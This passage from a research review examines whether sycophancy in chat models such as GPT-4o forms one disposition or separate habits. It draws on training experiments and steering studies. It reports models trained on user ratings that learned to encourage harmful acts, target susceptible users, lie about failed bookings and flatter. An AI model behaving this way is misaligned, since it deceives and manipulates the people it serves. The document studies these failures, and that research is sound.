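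People found the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. But they did not rate either sycophantic version significantly higher than the default. Training on ratings like these would make a model less candid but would do little to make it flatter people extravagantly. Each study had only about 50 people per version, so Naveed and Fain could have missed a modest preference for extra flattery. ChatGPT's users may also differ from paid participants, since OpenAI employees told the New York Times that users preferred HH's responses in the company's own tests.

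### Which explanations the evidence favours

Of the four explanations, a weakened restraint gains the most support from this evidence. The open models were sycophantic before their own preference training, and GPT-4o agreed with far more bad claims when it had a profile of the user. Preference training made SmolLM3 and Tülu 3 less likely to abandon correct answers, so it can act as the kind of restraint that OpenAI believed its April changes had weakened. If ratings mainly penalise candour, as Naveed and Fain's results suggest, adding them to the reward could weaken such a restraint without teaching the model any new behaviour.

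The evidence also gives some support to the view that sycophancy consists of separate habits. Chatbot Arena's voters favoured agreeable answers about facts, morals and their own work, so a signal from similar users could have rewarded many kinds of agreement at once, without transfer between them. That makes a figure near 0.8 more reasonable than 0.4 in the Bayes' rule calculation. Even agreement alone may involve more than one habit, because deferring to claims and giving in to objections seem to arise at different stages of training, and Tülu 3's preference training moved two forms of sycophancy in opposite directions.

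There is only slight evidence that training makes models more agreeable by changing their character. Social sycophancy rose sharply when the open models learned to answer as assistants, and the training data that most strongly activated the sycophancy direction was unusually cheerful. Either finding could mean that models become more agreeable as they learn a friendly manner, but neither study trained a model on a friendly manner alone.

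These results don't rule out a shared disposition. They mostly concern agreement and validation, and none of them measured whether a model fuels anger or encourages impulsive acts. The best-documented behaviour in HH, by contrast, was extravagant praise. If GPT-4o did have a general tendency to seek approval, it could well have acquired it before April 2025, from example answers or earlier rounds of training, and the user feedback signal would only have needed to strengthen it.

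## Does sycophancy spread beyond the situations in which it was trained?

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), published five months before OpenAI withdrew HH, describes an experiment that closely resembled the April update. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta, to earn thumbs-up ratings. Another language model played the users and scored each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the best-scoring sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-scoring sixteenth as thumbs-down, trained Llama on both, and repeated the process over several rounds.

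They did this separately in four settings, each of which rewarded something undesirable.

| Setting | What the simulated users liked | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Encouragement to do something harmful that they already wanted to do | To encourage them and stop mentioning the consequences |
| Booking assistant | Not hearing that a booking had failed | To claim success, ignore the failure or discourage the booking |
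| Advice | Trying something risky that they were unsure about | To leave out the drawbacks, so that more users went ahead |
| Politics | Agreement with the view implied by their question | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Llama-3-8B-Instruct had already been through safety training. At first it behaved well, except that it gave some poor answers in the advice setting and was very ready to agree about politics. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. The same thing happened with Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters.

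These results show that ratings can teach a model several ways of pleasing people, but each model learned the behaviour its own setting rewarded. The models' behaviour in other situations is better evidence of whether they had acquired a general tendency.

### Learning whom to please

At first, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour. That is unrealistic for the therapy setting, because many people who describe an addiction want help resisting it. Williams and colleagues therefore split the simulated therapy users into a susceptible group, which rated encouragement highly, and a group that preferred sound advice. Notes resembling ChatGPT's saved memories described each user's character. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

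A hypothetical example shows why such a small minority matters. Suppose 2% of users are susceptible to harmful encouragement. They rate sound advice 4 and harmful encouragement 9, while other users rate them 8 and 3. A model that always gives sound advice averages 7.92, and one that always encourages harm averages 3.12. A model that encourages harm only in the susceptible users averages 8.02. That is only 0.1 points more than the first model, but the ratings include no penalty for targeting those users.

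The notes described susceptible users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, so the model could have drawn on what it had already learned about people. But it also learned to tell the groups apart when the only clue was that susceptible users liked red and the others liked blue. It learned the harmful behaviour faster with colours than with descriptions of character. In another version, the users' opening messages gave no clue, and the model had to work out who was susceptible during the conversation. In that version, it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of conversations with the others.

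Training on ratings can therefore make a model sensitive to who will approve. This resembles the earlier example of the novelist who values harsh editors, but it is an easier test because the ratings directly rewarded the model for treating the two groups differently. Since liking red doesn't suggest that someone wants encouragement to gamble, the model may have learned a separate habit of encouraging people who like red. Adapting to a preference that the ratings had never rewarded would be better evidence of an approval-seeking disposition.

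Williams and colleagues also gave the trained models two tests that Sharma and colleagues had developed. One measures whether a model changes its answer to a quiz question to match the user's suggestion. The other measures whether its feedback on a poem, argument or mathematical solution becomes more favourable when the user says they like the work. Training often had no effect on either score, even when every simulated user had rewarded bad behaviour. When 2% of the users were susceptible, the trained models scored no differently from the original model.

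This is evidence against the models having learned to please everyone. In both tests the user makes it fairly obvious what they would like to hear, so a model that had learned to please everyone should have become more sycophantic. The evidence is weaker for the model trained with 2% susceptible users, because it had learned that nearly everyone preferred sound advice, and nothing in the tests suggested that the user was an exception.

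HH was evidently less selective, since it flattered both ordinary users and people deliberately testing it. But it could also have been sycophantic in more selective ways that screenshots and average scores would not reveal.

#### Does it matter whether the user sees the answer?

If a model agrees with people to win their approval, it should have less reason to agree when they can't see its answer. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* tested this on four recent models, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic. In each test, a user suggested a wrong answer to a factual question that the model could answer correctly on its own. The researchers told the model either that the user would see its reply and might respond, or that only an independent grader would see it. The user's suggestion shifted the models' answers by about the same amount in both cases.

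The researchers checked separately that the models could identify who would see the answer and use that information when it mattered. However, they told the models in both cases that only factual correctness would affect their score, which may have removed a reason to please the user even when the user would see the answer. The experiment also covered only factual claims, so it doesn't show whether a model would praise a user's bad poem if the user would never see the praise.

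Still, the result suggests that ordinary deference to a user's claim may have little to do with approval. The models trained by Williams and colleagues responded to differences between users because the ratings they received depended on those differences.

#### Evidence of wider spread

Williams and colleagues found that harmful behaviour learned from training on ratings easily carried over to subjects they had left out of training within the same setting, and sometimes to a different setting. For example, the model trained to give risky advice consistently lied about failed bookings, though it had never been rewarded for doing so.

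This is some of the better evidence for a tendency that covers different behaviours. But hiding the drawbacks of a risky activity and hiding a failed booking both leave out unwelcome information, so a habit of leaving out such information could explain the spread without a general desire for approval.

In the booking setting, the researchers also used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The booking model stopped lying but started discouraging people from booking. A shared disposition to please would predict this apparent switch from one form of pleasing to another, but the remaining training data could also have taught the second behaviour directly, because users still gave low ratings to honest reports of failure. To show that the two behaviours had a common source, the researchers would have needed to suppress lying without continuing to reward discouragement.

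They also asked a model trained on a mixture of therapy users to write out its reasoning before answering. It nearly always justified harmful advice by claiming it was good for the user. In one case, it also wrote that it needed to validate a man's beliefs to keep him coming back. This may not show a real motive, because they had repeatedly pressed the model in its instructions to explain its goals, and a model's written reasoning may not reflect what caused its answer.

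### Spread across topics

Sycophancy spreads much more easily between topics when a model learns it by imitation. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five models on sycophantic answers to either legal or medical questions. They then tested the models on finance, security, sports, and whichever of law and medicine they had left out of training. In one training example, a user believes that a company accused of wrongdoing by a competitor should immediately send the competitor all its confidential information, and the answer calls this "the best course of action".

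The researchers varied how strongly they trained each model and used another language model to count its sycophantic answers. A model that became sycophantic on legal questions became about as sycophantic on the other topics, whether training had changed its legal answers a little or a lot.

To describe the relationship, they converted each rate into a position on the standard bell curve. The function Φ gives the proportion of the curve that lies to the left of a position, and Φ⁻¹ goes the other way, from a proportion to a position. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes about 0.84 and 98% becomes about 2.05. This stretches out differences near 0% and 100%, where rates would otherwise bunch together. The converted rates lie close to a straight line:

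Φ⁻¹(rate on the new topic) ≈ α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate on the trained topic).

α sets the height of the line and β its slope. For sycophancy, α was close to 0 and β close to 1. A model that gives sycophantic answers to 80% of legal questions has a position of 0.84, so its predicted position for finance is also about 0.84, or sycophantic answers to about 80% of finance questions.

Other behaviours may spread less completely. Mukherjee and colleagues also trained models to give unsafe advice and generally found shallower slopes. With a slope of 0.6 and an invented α of −0.5, a rate of 80% on the trained topic would predict a position of 0.6 × 0.84 − 0.5, or about 0, on the new topic, which means the model would give unsafe advice there about 50% of the time.

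The researchers then checked whether a line fitted to four of the models could predict the behaviour of the fifth. They did this for every model and every pair of topics, making 40 tests for sycophancy. The median R² was 0.94, where 1 means perfect predictions and 0 means predictions no better than always guessing the model's own average.

The predictions are less precise than that suggests. They typically missed by 9.9 percentage points, so a model predicted to be sycophantic 80% of the time could easily be closer to 70% or 90%. For unsafe advice, the median R² was only 0.67, yet the typical error was almost the same, at 10.1 points. Sycophancy's R² may be higher partly because sycophancy varied more between the training runs, so errors of a similar size were a smaller share of the variation.

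These models learned by imitating sycophantic answers rather than from ratings. Every training example showed them exactly what to do, so a reward for sycophancy on one topic may affect other topics less readily than this training did.

The evidence also concerns spread across topics, not across behaviours. In the published examples, a user introduces himself and states a risky belief, and the model endorses it. If the test questions take the same form, a single habit of endorsing whatever belief the user states could produce equal rates of endorsement on every topic. Mukherjee and colleagues did not test whether the models also overpraised poems or gave up correct answers when users objected.

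The experiment suggests that HH's flattery across many topics is weak evidence about how broad the reward was. The natural explanation is that users rewarded flattery on many topics, but a much narrower signal might have been enough. If users had mostly rewarded flattery about their writing, for instance, HH might still have learned to flatter them about their businesses.

#### Beyond pleasing the user

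There is less evidence that training a model to be sycophantic makes it behave badly in general. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, Baek, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models from two families on a public collection of sycophantic answers. They tested whether the models repeated common falsehoods, complied with harmful requests, expressed disturbing values or lied about facts. Bad behaviour on these tests rose by less than 5 percentage points.

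So the models did not become generally dishonest or malicious. But these results are weak evidence about whether they were disposed to seek approval, because most of the tests offer no obvious way to please anyone by behaving badly, and a model that seeks approval need not behave badly otherwise.

### Does a warmer tone bring agreement with it?

If the change-of-character explanation is right, a warmer manner might have been enough to make GPT-4o agree with people more. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) tested a version of this idea on five models, including the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

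The researchers began with 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT, containing 3,667 replies. They instructed GPT-4o to rewrite each reply in a warmer style while preserving its exact meaning and factual accuracy, then trained the five models to imitate the rewritten replies. In the published example, a user who feels down says they think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them, while the warm model sympathises and agrees.

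The main tests used questions with verifiable answers. The original models got between 4% and 35% of them wrong, depending on the test. Training for warmth raised the error rate by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on questions that invite common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and disinformation, and 4.9 on trivia.

Warm models had error rates about 7 points higher than the originals on plain questions and 11 points higher when the user stated a false belief. The difference was 12.1 points when the user also expressed an emotion.

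The errors behind the first figure can't come from agreeing with the user, because someone who asks a plain medical question hasn't indicated which answer would please them. Roughly 7 of the 11 extra points therefore seem to reflect a general loss of accuracy, leaving about 4 that depend on the user's false belief. Warmth did increase sycophancy, but by less than the 11-point figure suggests.

The results for Baek and colleagues' models also suggest that warmth reduces accuracy in some way that doesn't depend on a tendency to agree. Training these models on sycophantic answers raised their errors on questions about common misconceptions by less than 5 points, compared with 8.4 points for the warm models. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and methods.

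The effects of different emotions also fit a change of character better than approval-seeking. Even when users stated no false belief, sadness widened the gap between warm and original models from 7.4 to 11.9 points, while anger made no significant difference. Approval-seeking would give a model at least as much reason to placate an angry user as to comfort a sad one, but a character modelled on a kind friend might well soften the facts mainly for a sad user.

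#### Was warmth really the cause?

Any additional training can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained some of the same models on replies rewritten to be direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The error rates of these "cold" models changed by between a 3-point rise and a 13-point fall. The preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), reported this check for two models, and the published version added GPT-4o, whose cold version performed about as well as the original model.

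Loss of general ability, weaker safeguards and shorter replies explain little of the result. The warm models did about as well as the originals on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. They refused harmful requests at similar rates. Their replies were shorter on average, but adjusting for length reduced the effect only from 7.43 to 6.99 points.

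Asking for warmth in the system prompt also increased errors, though less than training did, and less consistently. This makes it more plausible that HH's original prompt, which included an instruction to match the user's vibe, contributed to the problem.

However, the experiment doesn't completely separate tone from sycophancy. The researchers defined warmth to include validating language as well as empathy and informality, so their training data directly taught one of the behaviours that OpenAI later found in HH. They compared 50 of the rewritten replies with the originals to check that the rewriting had kept their content, but some of the others may have softened a correction without openly changing a fact.

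They also mostly measured factual errors. They found early evidence that warm models affirmed users too readily when giving personal advice, but did not test whether the models praised weak work extravagantly or encouraged anger. Their results still support the change-of-character explanation much more strongly than the cheerful training data that Yang and colleagues found does. OpenAI had said that it adjusted GPT-4o's personality, and in these experiments changing GPT-4o's manner was enough to make it agree with false beliefs more often.

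### Sycophancy from apparently neutral data

A model can also become sycophantic when its training examples contain almost no sycophancy. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) studied the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3. The researchers asked the model 1,000 factual questions that it could answer correctly, then challenged each answer with one of 11 responses, such as "Are you sure?" or a claim that a textbook disagreed. The model gave up its correct answer 12% of the time before preference training and 32% of the time afterwards.

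Yang and colleagues had found an increase of only 3.3 points at the same stage. Their escalating arguments already persuaded the model so often that the rate had less room to rise. A brief challenge may have shown more clearly what preference training had changed.

Most of the increase came from pairs of answers to the same prompt, in which a large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote the preferred answer and a much smaller one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote the rejected answer. The developers assumed that the larger model's answers would usually be better. When Blank and colleagues trained OLMo 3 on these pairs alone, it gave up 35% of its correct answers. When they swapped the labels, so that training favoured the smaller model's answers, the rate fell to 0.6%.

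Very few of the examples could have taught this behaviour directly. Only 4% of the full preference dataset consisted of conversations with several turns. A user corrected a fact in just 11 examples, none of which showed a model wrongly giving in. Overall, the preferred answers endorsed the user's position slightly less often than the rejected answers did (5.9% versus 6.4%). When only one answer in a pair endorsed a false premise, it was the preferred answer just 10.6% of the time.

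The preference data slightly discouraged agreement with false claims, so the mechanism that Shapira and colleagues described can't easily explain the increase. In that mechanism, preference data reward agreement and training amplifies the bias.

The explanation probably lies in the models that wrote the answers. When challenged, Qwen3-32B gave up correct answers 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B. Preference training pushed OLMo 3 to resemble the larger model and differ from the smaller one, apparently including in ways that no single answer revealed. Blank and colleagues repeated the training with 15 pairs of models and compared the result with

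ln(sycophancy rate of the preferred model ÷ sycophancy rate of the rejected model).

For the original pair, this number is ln(22.5), or about 3.1, and swapping the labels makes it −3.1. Across the 15 pairs, it accounted for about 76% of the variation in how sycophantic the trained models became.

Many examples in the data each contributed a little to the sycophancy. Removing the 60,000 that seemed most responsible did not reduce it, while training on about 75,000 chosen at random was enough to produce the full effect. Training the model to imitate the preferred answers, without comparing them to the rejected ones, produced less than half the increase, so the difference between the two models mattered more than anything visible in the preferred answers.

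This complicates the transfer test proposed earlier. If a model trained to praise poems starts abandoning correct answers, it may simply have inherited the habits of a more sycophantic model that wrote the praise. An experimenter would need to vary the author of the examples as well as their content.

The work by Blank and colleagues also suggests one way that fresher data could have contributed to the April update. If OpenAI's new examples included answers written by a sycophantic model, HH could have picked up the behaviour even though the answers looked harmless. OpenAI hasn't described the data in enough detail to show whether that happened. Blank and colleagues tested only small models and one form of sycophancy, so their results don't show that praise or emotional validation would spread in the same way.

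### Why some training spreads further

The studies differ in both the training they used and the kind of spread they measured.

| Training | Where the effect appeared | Where it was small or absent |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings from simulated users (Williams and colleagues) | New subjects in the same setting; sometimes other settings | Users who rewarded sound advice; often, standard sycophancy tests |
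| Imitating sycophantic legal or medical answers (Mukherjee and colleagues) | Other topics, at nearly the same rate | Other behaviours not tested |
| Imitating sycophantic answers (Baek and colleagues) | Other topics not reported | Lying, harmful requests and disturbing values |
| Imitating warm replies (Ibrahim and colleagues) | Factual errors and agreement with false beliefs | Harmful requests; mostly, general knowledge and mathematics |
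| Preferring a more sycophantic model's answers (Blank and colleagues) | Giving up correct answers when challenged | Other behaviours not tested |

One possible explanation is that a behaviour spreads until something in training limits it. The legal answers in Mukherjee and colleagues' experiment were all sycophantic, so training gave the models no reason to answer finance questions differently. The mixed therapy users did provide a limit, because some rated encouragement highly and others rated the same encouragement poorly. Blank and colleagues' pairs consistently favoured the larger model, whatever the prompt, so training on them pushed the model in the same direction everywhere.

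Researchers could test this by adding candid medical answers to the sycophantic legal ones in the training data. If such limits affect how far sycophancy spreads, the model should also become less sycophantic about finance, or at least less predictable there. This explanation can't be complete, though, because Williams and colleagues' models often scored no higher on standard sycophancy tests even when every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour. Those tests may have been too unlike the training conversations.

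ChatGPT's ratings would have contained many limits of this kind if users punished some forms of sycophancy and rewarded others. That might explain why there is no clear public case of HH giving up a correct answer under pressure, though people may be less likely to share such cases.

The content of the reward matters as well as its limits. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that a rubric favouring "self-expression" increased inappropriate agreement, while one favouring "clinical precision" reduced it. Different forms of sycophancy can also arise at different stages of training. In the models that Yang and colleagues studied, validation and reluctance to give direct advice rose sharply during supervised fine-tuning, but acceptance of users' assumptions was already common in the base models. A change that spreads easily across topics may therefore barely affect some forms of sycophancy.

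Some of the spread could also come from weakening the effects of earlier training. The models that imitated sycophantic legal answers may already have had a tendency to agree with people about everything, which earlier training had suppressed. A few thousand examples could then have weakened that suppression on all topics at once. This would explain the nearly equal rates even if the models learned nothing new about finance or sport.

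Williams and colleagues came closest to running the proposed test of a shared disposition. They rewarded models for encouraging or agreeing with people in one setting, then checked whether the models also adopted users' wrong answers to quiz questions, which they often did not. But the model trained to give risky advice did start lying about bookings, which looks more like a shared disposition.

Together, these two results may barely change the probability of a shared disposition, as a Bayes' rule calculation with invented figures illustrates. Suppose the unchanged quiz scores had a probability of 0.3 under a shared disposition and 0.8 under separate habits. Someone who thought a shared disposition was 50% likely would then lower that to about 27%. If the lies about bookings had probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2 under the same two explanations, the estimate would rise again to about 48%. Both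 results also come from small models with simulated users. A clearer answer would require training a model on praise alone, using examples from an author that isn't otherwise sycophantic, and then testing it for the other behaviours that OpenAI listed.

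## Do agreement, praise and validation share a mechanism inside the model?

The training experiments evaluated models by their answers, but researchers can also look inside a model to see whether praise, agreement and emotional validation depend on the same activity. If a single disposition to please produced all three in HH, something in its network should strengthen or weaken them together. Nobody outside OpenAI can examine HH, so the evidence comes from smaller models whose internals researchers can inspect.

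### How a steering direction works

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. At each layer, it represents every word or word fragment as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. To find a steering direction for praise, researchers record the activations for many replies that contain praise and many similar replies that don't. They average each set and subtract:

direction = average activations with praise − average activations without praise.

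For example, if the activations had only two numbers and averaged (3, 1) with praise and (1, 1) without it, the direction would be the difference, (2, 0). The researchers then add a multiple of this direction to the activations while the model writes. If the model praises people more when they add it and less when they subtract it, the direction affects praise rather than merely correlating with it.

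The cosine of the angle between two directions measures how closely they align. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two directions chosen at random are almost always close to right angles. Any two unrelated features would therefore have a low cosine, so steering is the more informative test.

### Separating praise from agreement

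The most detailed study of this kind is *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, which compares three behaviours: agreeing with a user's false claim, agreeing with a true one, and praising the user. Its 8,000 arithmetic examples use problems such as 18 − 12. Eight more datasets, each with about 4,000 examples, cover simple facts such as which country a city is in or what a Spanish word means. The researchers varied separately whether the user's claim was true and whether the reply contained praise. They introduced the user as a professor, for example a mathematician at the California Institute of Technology, so that praise for answering such easy questions would be excessive.

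A model may repeat a false claim because it can't produce the right answer, so the researchers kept only questions that the model could answer when no user had expressed an opinion. For each question, it had to give the right answer in at least 40 of 50 attempts and assign that answer at least 2.7 times the probability of any alternative.

In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for genuine and sycophantic agreement were almost identical, with a cosine of about 0.99. They began to diverge around layer 10, and by layer 25 the cosine was only about 0.07, though they moved somewhat closer again after layer 30. Llama 3.3 70B showed a similar change, with the directions misclassifying 42% of sycophantic agreements as genuine in its early layers but only 7% in its late layers. So although the model gives the same answer in both cases, its activations differ depending on whether it would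 otherwise have rejected what it is agreeing with.

The cosine similarity between praise and either kind of agreement stayed below 0.2 in every layer of Qwen3-30B, and the same pattern appeared in four other models.

They then steered three of the models. The table shows the average change across layers in the targeted behaviour and in whichever of the other two behaviours changed more.

| Model | Behaviour steered | Change in that behaviour (points) | Largest change in another (points) |
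|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | Sycophantic agreement | 16.6 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | Genuine agreement | 8.7 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-30B | Praise | 9.3 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | Sycophantic agreement | 10.4 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | Genuine agreement | 4.1 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | Praise | 3.9 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Sycophantic agreement | 7.1 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Genuine agreement | 7.6 | 2.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Praise | 38.8 | 7.9 |

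Steering mostly changed the behaviour it targeted. The separation is least clean for praise in Llama, where another behaviour moved by almost 8 points.

The models knew all the answers in the original test, so they almost never agreed with a false claim before steering. Reducing genuine agreement therefore could not have reduced sycophantic agreement much further, even if the two had a common cause. The researchers repeated the experiment on harder questions, where Qwen3-30B agreed with misinformation 49.8% of the time before steering. Steering sycophantic agreement still changed it 4.5 times as much as it changed genuine agreement. Steering genuine agreement was less selective, changing it 2.9 times as much as it changed sycophantic agreement.

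They also tested longer conversations in which a user keeps pressing a false assumption. Steering towards sycophantic agreement made the model give in about a quarter of a turn sooner, while steering towards genuine agreement made almost no difference. The two kinds of steering had similar effects on how often the model changed its position, and neither affected praise.

The evidence about praise is more artificial. The researchers wrote the praise into the replies, and measured the effect of steering by having the model complete the phrase "you are" with an adjective. Neither closely resembles ChatGPT telling Goldman that her outline was "absolutely pivotal". The experiments also used arithmetic and simple facts, subjects on which models seldom give effusive praise. In their later study of praise, Vennemeyer and colleagues found that human judges considered GPT-5.4's praise excessive in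 2.8% of its replies about school mathematics and 49.6% of its replies about moral problems. A model might well praise people for different reasons in those two settings.

*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* shows that models can represent and produce praise separately from agreement. These are only two of the behaviours relevant to HH. The paper did not test whether a model that validates a user's anger or encourages a risky plan relies on the internal direction for agreement, the one for praise, or a third.

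### What one sycophancy direction can prove

Other researchers have treated sycophancy as a single trait. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues automated the subtraction described above and used the resulting directions to monitor and adjust character traits, including sycophancy. According to *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, they succeeded without distinguishing praise from agreement. This seems at first to contradict the separation, because if one direction controls sycophancy, it would appear to be a single trait.

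However, a single direction can control two unrelated behaviours. In a hypothetical model, moving the activations along (1, 0) increases praise and moving them along (0, 1) increases agreement. Half of the sycophantic examples in a dataset contain only praise, the other half contain only agreement, and the comparison examples contain neither. Subtracting the comparison average from the sycophantic average gives (0.5, 0.5), and adding that to the model's activations increases both behaviours. Researchers could therefore find a direction that increases sycophancy even though praise and agreement have separate mechanisms, because their dataset combined the two.

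A sycophancy direction may also capture a model's manner. In a preliminary comparison of small models, *Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2025) found that the sycophancy direction was closest to the direction for extraversion and had little in common with those for conscientiousness or emotionality.

A direction that reduces sycophancy may also affect other behaviour. Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, computed a direction from the difference between agreeing and disagreeing in a small Llama model, then tested both sides of 25 topics. On seven topics, the model usually agreed with whichever side the user took, such as that cats are better than dogs or that dogs are better than cats. Before steering, it agreed with these claims about as often as with true statements, such as that the Earth is round. Steering it towards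 disagreement cut its agreement by 89% on the seven topics and by 14% on the true statements.

The model's activations for these two kinds of agreement were quite distinct, but the steering direction overlapped equally with both. Buchan's result therefore shows one direction changing two things that the model represents differently. The effects may have differed in size because the model's opinion about cats was less firm than its belief that the Earth is round, so the same steering changed the opinion but not the belief.

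A direction can also produce a behaviour that doesn't normally depend on it. In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) instructed a Gemma model to play three sycophantic characters: a harmony-seeker, an approval-seeker and a conflict-avoider. They then added small sets of directions associated with each character to the model's neutral activations, which reproduced 98% of the approval-seeker's behavioural shift, 86% of the harmony-seeker's and 40% of the conflict-avoider's. But removing such directions while the model was playing a character changed its output by less than 7%, so it evidently had other ways to produce the same behaviour.

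The results for the three characters don't clearly support either side of the dispute. The three could be told apart perfectly from the model's activations from layer 14 onwards, although a classifier that saw only the replies was right just 57.8% of the time. Yet all three shared a dominant direction and relied on many of the same components. The perfect separation is also weaker evidence of separate mechanisms than it seems, because the model was given a different instruction for each character. When the researchers used only the situation to elicit the behaviour, they could still distinguish the three 96.7% of the time, but the situations also differed between the three.

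When the model was assigned no character, its activations were closest to the conflict-avoider's about 85% of the time. Jain and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback makes models conflict-avoidant by default, not approval-seeking. That would matter for HH, since a model could agree with everyone to avoid friction without being disposed to win their approval. But the match may have occurred because the instruction to avoid conflict changed the model's activations least. The researchers warn against reading the labels as real motives, and they tested only one model.

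Failing to find a direction also proves little. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports that neither model it tested had a usable direction for giving in to objections, but the models may still have had a mechanism for it that a simple subtraction could not capture. The paper also describes an experiment in which directions for doubt and scrutiny achieved 68 to 98% of the reduction in sycophancy that a purpose-built sycophancy direction did, though they overlapped very little with it. Two directions can therefore be nearly perpendicular and still affect the same behaviour.

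### A common cause further back

Steering praise and agreement separately shows that one can change without the other. It does not rule out a shared mechanism earlier in the model's processing that drives both. If such a mechanism exists, weakening it would reduce both praise and agreement.

In *No Matter Who You Are*, Sun, Jun and colleagues (2026) may have found something like a shared mechanism. They suspected that models become sycophantic partly because later training teaches them to treat text as a message from someone, whereas a base model only continues a document. They looked for features that respond to the presence of an addressee, using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the model's activations into many more specific components. In one comparison, they gave a model the same text with an instruction either to respond to what the user said or to continue the passage.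 For each instruction, they chose the component whose activity increased most relative to the other instruction and used it as a feature they could add to the model.

The table shows the effect of adding these features to two trained chat models. The last three behaviours come from posts in which people ask whether they were in the wrong in a personal conflict. Higher scores mean more sycophancy.

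| Behaviour | Model | Feature for continuing text added | No steering | Feature for responding to someone added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving up a correct answer | Gemma 2 9B | 74 | 75 | 85 |
| Giving up a correct answer | Llama 3.1 8B | 67 | 72 | 75 |
| Validating the user | Gemma 2 9B | 41 | 50 | 81 |
| Validating the user | Llama 3.1 8B | 25 | 50 | 62 |
| Avoiding direct advice | Gemma 2 9B | 77 | 83 | 91 |
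| Avoiding direct advice | Llama 3.1 8B | 64 | 75 | 87 |
| Accepting the user's assumptions | Gemma 2 9B | 14 | 24 | 37 |
| Accepting the user's assumptions | Llama 3.1 8B | 22 | 36 | 46 |

All four behaviours rose and fell together in both models. Steering probably didn't cause this by damaging the models generally, because the two features had opposite effects. This is the best evidence so far that emotional validation and giving up correct answers can have a common cause. In the base models, similar steering had no consistent effect, although Llama's base model gave up correct answers less often (29%, down from 48%) when the feature for continuing text was added.

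When the researchers switched off an addressee feature while the chat models judged personal conflicts, activity in a separate sycophancy feature fell by 74% in Gemma and disappeared in Llama. The effect was less consistent on factual questions, where activity fell by 98% in Llama but rose by 11% in Gemma.

They also trained a base model on conversations in which the other speaker was always labelled "John" instead of "user". The model was about as sycophantic towards people whose names it had never seen in that role as it was towards John, so its sycophancy was not specific to John.

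Such a common cause need not be a disposition to seek approval. A model must recognise that someone is there before it can please them, but also before it can answer their question, greet them or refuse their request. Strengthening that recognition might amplify everything the model has learned to do in conversation, including several unrelated sycophantic habits. To tell these possibilities apart, the researchers would need to check whether the same features also increase responses people dislike, such as unwanted warnings. They did not measure praise either, so their results don't conflict with the finding that praise and agreement can be steered separately.

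The April update could have increased both praise and agreement even if they have separate mechanisms. In the two-number model above, one round of training might shift the activations by (1, 1), increasing both. Someone who later subtracted (1, 0) would remove the increase in praise but leave the increase in agreement, and might conclude that the two were unrelated. The mechanisms would indeed be separate, but the same round of training would have strengthened both.

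### Do the behaviours rise and fall together?

Scores on the four *Syco-bench* tests are weakly correlated. This seems to count against sycophancy having one source, because models with a lot of one form might then be expected to have a lot of the others. Duffy says the tests may measure fairly independent aspects of sycophancy, or some may not measure it very well. None of the four is primarily a test of praise.

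Noisy tests could also hide a strong relationship. In the standard formula,

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test A × reliability of test B),

where reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between models. If the true correlation is 0.8 but each test has a reliability of 0.5, the observed correlation will be only 0.4. And developers may have trained their models to resist the easiest forms of sycophancy to test, which would weaken the correlations even if all forms originally had one source.

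People's impressions of chatbots are more unified. For *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues asked people to read a conversation between a user and a chatbot and rate the chatbot on statements such as "Showed excessive flattery." The ratings formed three groups, which the researchers called uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. One general factor behind all the ratings accounted for an estimated 70% of the variation in total scores in the study that established the scale and 61% in the second study (omega-hierarchical of 0.70 and 0.61), with about 290 people in each. But a statistical model with only a general factor fitted the second study's ratings significantly worse than one with three related factors.

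This general factor describes how people judged the chatbots, not how the chatbots worked. Someone who finds a chatbot obsequious may also notice its agreement more. The researchers also created part of the correlation by instructing some chatbots to be agreeable and flattering and others to challenge the user. A rough estimate from the published averages and spreads is that this difference alone would have produced a correlation between ratings of agreement and obsequiousness of about 0.50 in the first study and 0.30 in the second. The actual correlations were 0.61 and 0.49.

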